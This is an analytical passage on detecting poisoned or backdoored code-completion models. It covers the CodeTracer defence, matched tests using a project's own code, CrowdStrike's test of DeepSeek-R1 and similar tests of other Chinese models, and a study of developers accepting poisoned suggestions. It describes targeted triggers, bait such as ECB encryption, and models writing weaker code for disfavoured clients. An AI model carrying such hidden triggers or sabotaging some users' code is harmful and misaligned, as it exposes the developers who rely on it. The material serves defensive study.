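1. A separate language model reads the suggestion and the code before it, and writes a structured description of what is unsafe about it. The description includes other ways of writing the same flaw.
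2. CodeTracer divides every training file into functions and converts each function, along with the unsafe snippet, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It keeps the 500 files with the most similar function. Comparing functions prevents a small piece of bad code from getting lost in a long file.
3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

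Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, mostly with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 25 to 72 clean ones. For the attack modelled on the 2021 study, between a third and two-fifths of the files it flagged were poisoned, compared with under 0.4% in the clustering example. After the team removed the flagged files, that attack's success rate fell from between 52% and 89% to 3% or less. Tracing one suggestion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

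Older defences did poorly in the same setting. For one of the vulnerabilities under the 2021-style attack, the static analyser CodeQL missed 53% of the poisoned files, a language model asked to spot them missed 77%, and k-means clustering missed 73%. The comparison favours CodeTracer, though, because only CodeTracer had an example of the bad suggestion.

In harder tests, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poison among 8 million clean files, and at most 5% when the attacker knew how it worked and tried to evade it.

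None of the tests used poison aimed at a named repository or developer. One set used what the researchers call a "targeted code trigger", a term from *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. One example in that paper is the line that imports Requests, a Python library. A huge number of unrelated developers use that line, so it identifies only a kind of code.

CodeTracer would probably also work on a targeted attack, because it looks for the unsafe code, which is in the poisoned files whatever the targeting feature is. It would probably not flag the contrast examples, but leaving them in the data would do no harm. The files it found might also reveal the victim, because many of them would contain the same project's name.

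CodeTracer could miss poison in large attacks, since it examines only 500 candidates by default and the 2021 attacks used at least 800 poisoned files. Raising the limit seems practical, because with 5,000 candidates it still missed at most 4% of the poison in the main test.

Getting the first report may be harder after a selective targeted attack than after an untargeted one, where any user might notice the insecure suggestion. Almost everyone who sees a targeted suggestion works on one project, and one of them has to recognise it as insecure and report it. CodeTracer also relies on honest reports. An attacker could invent a bad suggestion to get somebody else's files removed, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review reports first.

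CodeTracer can't help against weight poisoning, which leaves no poisoned files in the company's data. Most users can't use it either, because they can't see the training data. They can only examine the model's output, as Yan and colleagues' scanner does.

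## Testing a completer on one's own code

A developer checking a completer for a targeted attack should test it on the project's own code, because public benchmarks lack the text that identifies the project. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows a similar problem with general behaviour. Models trained partly on insecure code looked well behaved in a standard evaluation, whatever the share of insecure code. But with a system prompt about coding, models trained on a larger share gave more misaligned answers.

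Ordinary models also write a lot of insecure code. In *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Lagonsin (2026) reports a test of four leading models, paid for by the security company Checkmarx, on 200 tasks. The newest models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. One insecure suggestion in a project's files is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. It is more suspicious if the suggestion becomes secure when the developer removes the project's name.

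### A matched comparison

A possible victim can test for this by giving the completer the same security choice with and without the text that identifies the project:

1. List the security choices that the project makes, such as encryption modes, protocol versions, database queries and system commands.
2. For each choice, take a real file and cut it off just before the choice.
3. Make a second version in which invented text replaces the project's module names, headers, author lines and file paths.
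4. Run both versions with the same settings, and record how often the completer makes the insecure choice.
5. Repeat everything with another model.

The second model is needed because a project's own code can make an honest completer less secure. If the rest of the project uses ECB, a good completer may suggest ECB there too. Suppose the results look like this:

| Model | Insecure with the project's text | Insecure with neutral text | Difference |
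|---|---|---|---|
| Completer under test | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Comparison model | 12% | 6% | 6 points |

The project's text raises the rate in both models, but by 29 points more in the completer under test. In general, the quantity of interest is

$$D = (p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}})_{\text{tested}} - (p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}})_{\text{comparison}}$$

A large $D$ justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model, since two unpoisoned models can also respond differently to the same project.

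Replacing the identifying text is better than deleting it, because a shorter prompt can itself change the suggestion. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), which studies how repository context affects the security of generated code, includes a placebo condition for a similar reason. The model receives security code from an unrelated project, which helps separate the effect of relevant context from the effect of extra text.

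Replacement can also miss the feature that triggers the attack. basicRAT's signature was an encoding line and some blank space, which a tester searching for names would leave in place. A completer poisoned against it would then suggest ECB at the same rate in both versions, so comparing them would not reveal the attack. The tester should therefore also compare the rates of insecure suggestions between models, and test the same security choice in files from an unrelated project.

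Comparing two completers trained on the same public code may miss poisoning, because both may have learned from the same poisoned files. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with several other models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. The released model's answers differed clearly from those of the other models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. A test should therefore use the exact version that developers will use, through the same service.

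### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known test of this kind changed the stated client instead of a repository's text. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. It added an irrelevant description to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". With 121 descriptions and five runs of each combination, this made 30,250 requests per model.

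With no added description, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this relative increase of 43% as "almost 50%".

Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If the grader is right 91% of the time on both secure and vulnerable code, whoever the client is, it shrinks a true difference by a factor of

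$$0.91 + 0.91 - 1 = 0.82$$

A true difference of 10 points would then appear as 8.2. But a grader that judged code that mentioned Tibet more harshly could create a difference where none existed. It is unclear from the published method whether the grader could see the client's description or whether its accuracy varied between clients.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggested that training on politically approved answers had taught the model to associate some groups with bad things, and that this affected its code. The think tank FDD (2025) instead presented the report as evidence of a growing threat of "adversarial influence" from Chinese models. Testing the model's output can't establish the cause. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in new risks, as do several companies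 that have since run similar tests.

### How much could be chance

Each description received 250 answers (50 tasks, five runs each). If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and all answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

The 8.2-point rise is thus about 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points. On its own, it would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

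But it was one of many comparisons. The published list gives 121 descriptions if 13 named organisations stand alone and 12 settings combine with nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in both lists. One of these is the plain prompt, and the other 120 are compared with it. If no description had any effect, about six comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance, and about one would show a rise of 8.2 points or more. A strict correction for 120 comparisons would require a difference of about 13 points.

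CrowdStrike says several descriptions had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't publish the rates for all of them or explain how it corrected for the number tested. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected the company had picked out its worst results, because it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other clients in Tibet.

The design could have supported a much stronger test. Twelve settings combined with Tibet give 3,000 answers, and the same settings without a place give another 3,000. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about one percentage point.

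The plain prompt is also a loose control for the prompt about a Tibetan industrial control system, which adds both Tibet and the industrial setting. In *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, midian182 reports an earlier figure from CrowdStrike's research, published in September 2025. When the prompt specified an industrial control system but named no group, 22.8% of answers contained flaws. If that figure comes from the same test, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 250 answers.

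The September figures also included a much larger effect for the Islamic State. Tom's Hardware reports that when it was the client, 42.1% of answers had flaws and 61% of requests were refused. Even if refusals left only about 100 answers to grade, the 19-point rise from 22.8% would be more than three standard errors. Many countries besides China oppose the Islamic State, so this result fits a general reaction to groups with a bad reputation better than a plan to harm Beijing's opponents.

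All these calculations treat the answers as independent, but five answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A tester can deal with this by working out the difference between the two versions separately for each task and then averaging. With $m$ tasks and a standard deviation $s_d$ between their differences, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, 50 tasks give a standard error of 4.2 points. Once each task's rate is well estimated, running the same tasks again reduces the error only a little, while adding new tasks keeps reducing it.

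A company testing its own project has an easier statistical problem than CrowdStrike, because it can decide beforehand to make one comparison. If it tries 20 possible features instead, at least one will probably look suspicious by chance. It should then retest that feature on security choices it hasn't used yet.

### Attempts to repeat the result

An independent attempt to reproduce the DeepSeek finding failed. gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* compared two of the politically sensitive descriptions with a control, using 20 tasks with five runs each. A language model graded the code, and the results showed no noticeable difference. The result was the same when the grader answered a yes-or-no question about each flaw, and in a test with 282 examples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that grades code by static analysis.

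This is only weak evidence against the original finding. If CrowdStrike's rates are right, a test with 100 answers per description would detect the 8.2-point rise only about 28% of the time, and one with 282 answers about 64% of the time. In the first test, the grader also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a sensitive description, so the rate had little room to rise. gersonkroiz notes that the original post left out many details of the design, and that the team had no security background.

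Later tests by companies found similar effects in other Chinese models. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* reports more than 2,800 trials across five models and several kinds of user and task. Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed no such effect.

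*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports on a test by Hirundo, a company that sells a way of removing such behaviour. Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service for storing private secrets, changing only the client in the prompt. The team then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits, rather than asking a language model to grade the code. The attacks succeeded 19% more often against apps for a US defence contractor than against those for a Chinese one. The underlying rates were 70% and 59%, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*.

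With 190 apps for each client, the 11-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors. The exploits are better evidence of real vulnerabilities than a grader's score, but all the apps came from one task, so the result may not apply to other code. When the prompt included a security instruction, apps for the US contractor were still 27% more likely to be hackable than apps for a neutral client, though this comparison used only 70 apps for each prompt.

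The failed replication and the later positive results concern different models, so they don't contradict each other. None of these tests shows that anyone planted the behaviour, but they do show how a company could look for it, and that a small test can easily miss a modest effect.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the completer never suggests the bait in $n$ independent trials with the project's text. The true rate $p$ could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of $n$ clean trials would happen only 5% of the time:

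$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 trials produce no insecure suggestions, the true rate of such suggestions is probably below 1%. Detecting a strong attack takes far fewer trials. In 2021, a GPT-2 model with poisoned weights suggested ECB, an insecure encryption mode, first in 73.6% of the target's files, so testing ten suitable files would almost certainly have exposed the attack.

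This bound holds only if the trials are independent. Running ten files 30 times each gives 300 answers but tests only ten places in the code. If an attack always worked in 20% of places and never in the rest, a test of ten places would miss it about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). If none of the ten shows the attack, the share of affected places could still be as high as 26% (the $3/n$ shortcut is too rough for so few trials). Testing 300 different places would give a much tighter bound, though a small project may not have that many.

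If the software shows the model's probabilities, the tester can learn more from each place tested in the code. The tester can see in one run that the bait's probability has risen from 1% to 15%, even if the secure alternative still ranks first.

The tester must also guess which choices to examine, which is the harder problem. An attack on certificate checks won't show up in a test of encryption modes. The rule lists of static analysers and the project's past security bugs are reasonable starting points. But an attacker can choose a flaw that depends on the project's own logic, such as a missing permission check, which no general list would include.

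A test can also lack whatever activates the behaviour. The tester may have left out the file containing the targeting feature, or the behaviour may depend on the hardware or harness, as *FloatDoor* and *Kerkoporta* showed. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an agent in the environment where they will use it. For a coding agent, this means using the real harness, tools and folder names, but on an isolated machine without real passwords or customer data, since a compromised agent might do harm during the test.

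### From a suggestion to a vulnerability

A bad suggestion still has to get past the developer, any automatic checks and the code reviewer. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested the developer's check with 30 professional developers. Ten used a poisoned completer, ten used a poisoned tool that generated code from English descriptions, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools used a CodeGen model with about 6 billion parameters, and the kind of task triggered the poisoned behavior, regardless of who the developer was.

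The table shows the share of developers whose finished code was vulnerable. The figures in brackets show the share whose vulnerability came from accepting the poisoned suggestion.

| Security choice | Completer | Code from a description | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44% |
| Encryption mode | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11% |
| Database query | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
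| System command | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

The completer did less damage largely because developers used it less. Many searched the web first and pasted in an example, so the completer made no suggestion. Others typed out code they had just read and ignored the suggestions. The 30% for ECB is a share of all developers in the group, so the acceptance rate among those who saw the suggestion may have been higher.

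One developer had already chosen CBC when an unrelated error stopped his program. While he was fixing it, the completer suggested ECB and he accepted. He was one of four security specialists in the completer group. Three of them ended up with ECB, while none of the six other developers did. The specialists generally knew about such risks but said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

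With ten people per group, these percentages are rough. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The participants came from three companies. The tasks were unrelated to their real work, so they may have been less careful than usual. In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, Oh and colleagues found that 51% often or always trusted code from completers, compared with 12% for tools that write code from a description. In a follow-up, 92% of those who replied had not heard of poisoning attacks.

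More recent studies use unpoisoned assistants, but they give little reason to think that developers now catch more insecure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution in either condition, and many didn't realise that their code was insecure, even though they knew the researchers would assess its security. Iha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, cite a study of C programmers that found a smaller effect of AI help on security, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task and language.

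Reviewing matters more when an agent writes the code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed and observed 15 engineers who used AI assistants and found they had moved much of their security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Their trust in the assistant didn't match how sensitive the code was. No published study appears to have given developers a poisoned agent and measured how many of its insecure changes they approve.

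Static analysis can check each change to a project as well as a model's training files, and people can run it even if they don't suspect an attack. But developers can learn to ignore a scanner that raises false alarms. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), the analyser CodeQL raised two alarms on GPT-4o's code, and both were false.

The combined effect of these checks is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a poisoned completer suggests the bait at 70% of the relevant places, the developer accepts it 30% of the time, the scanner misses 40% of what gets through, and the reviewer misses half of the rest. The chance of a vulnerability at each place is

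$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.042$$

Over ten such places, the chance of at least one vulnerability is about 35%. If an agent writes the choice straight into the file, no developer separately decides whether to accept it, and that chance rises to about 78%. Both figures assume that the checks fail independently, which may not be true because an attacker would choose a bait that looks normal to both developers and reviewers.
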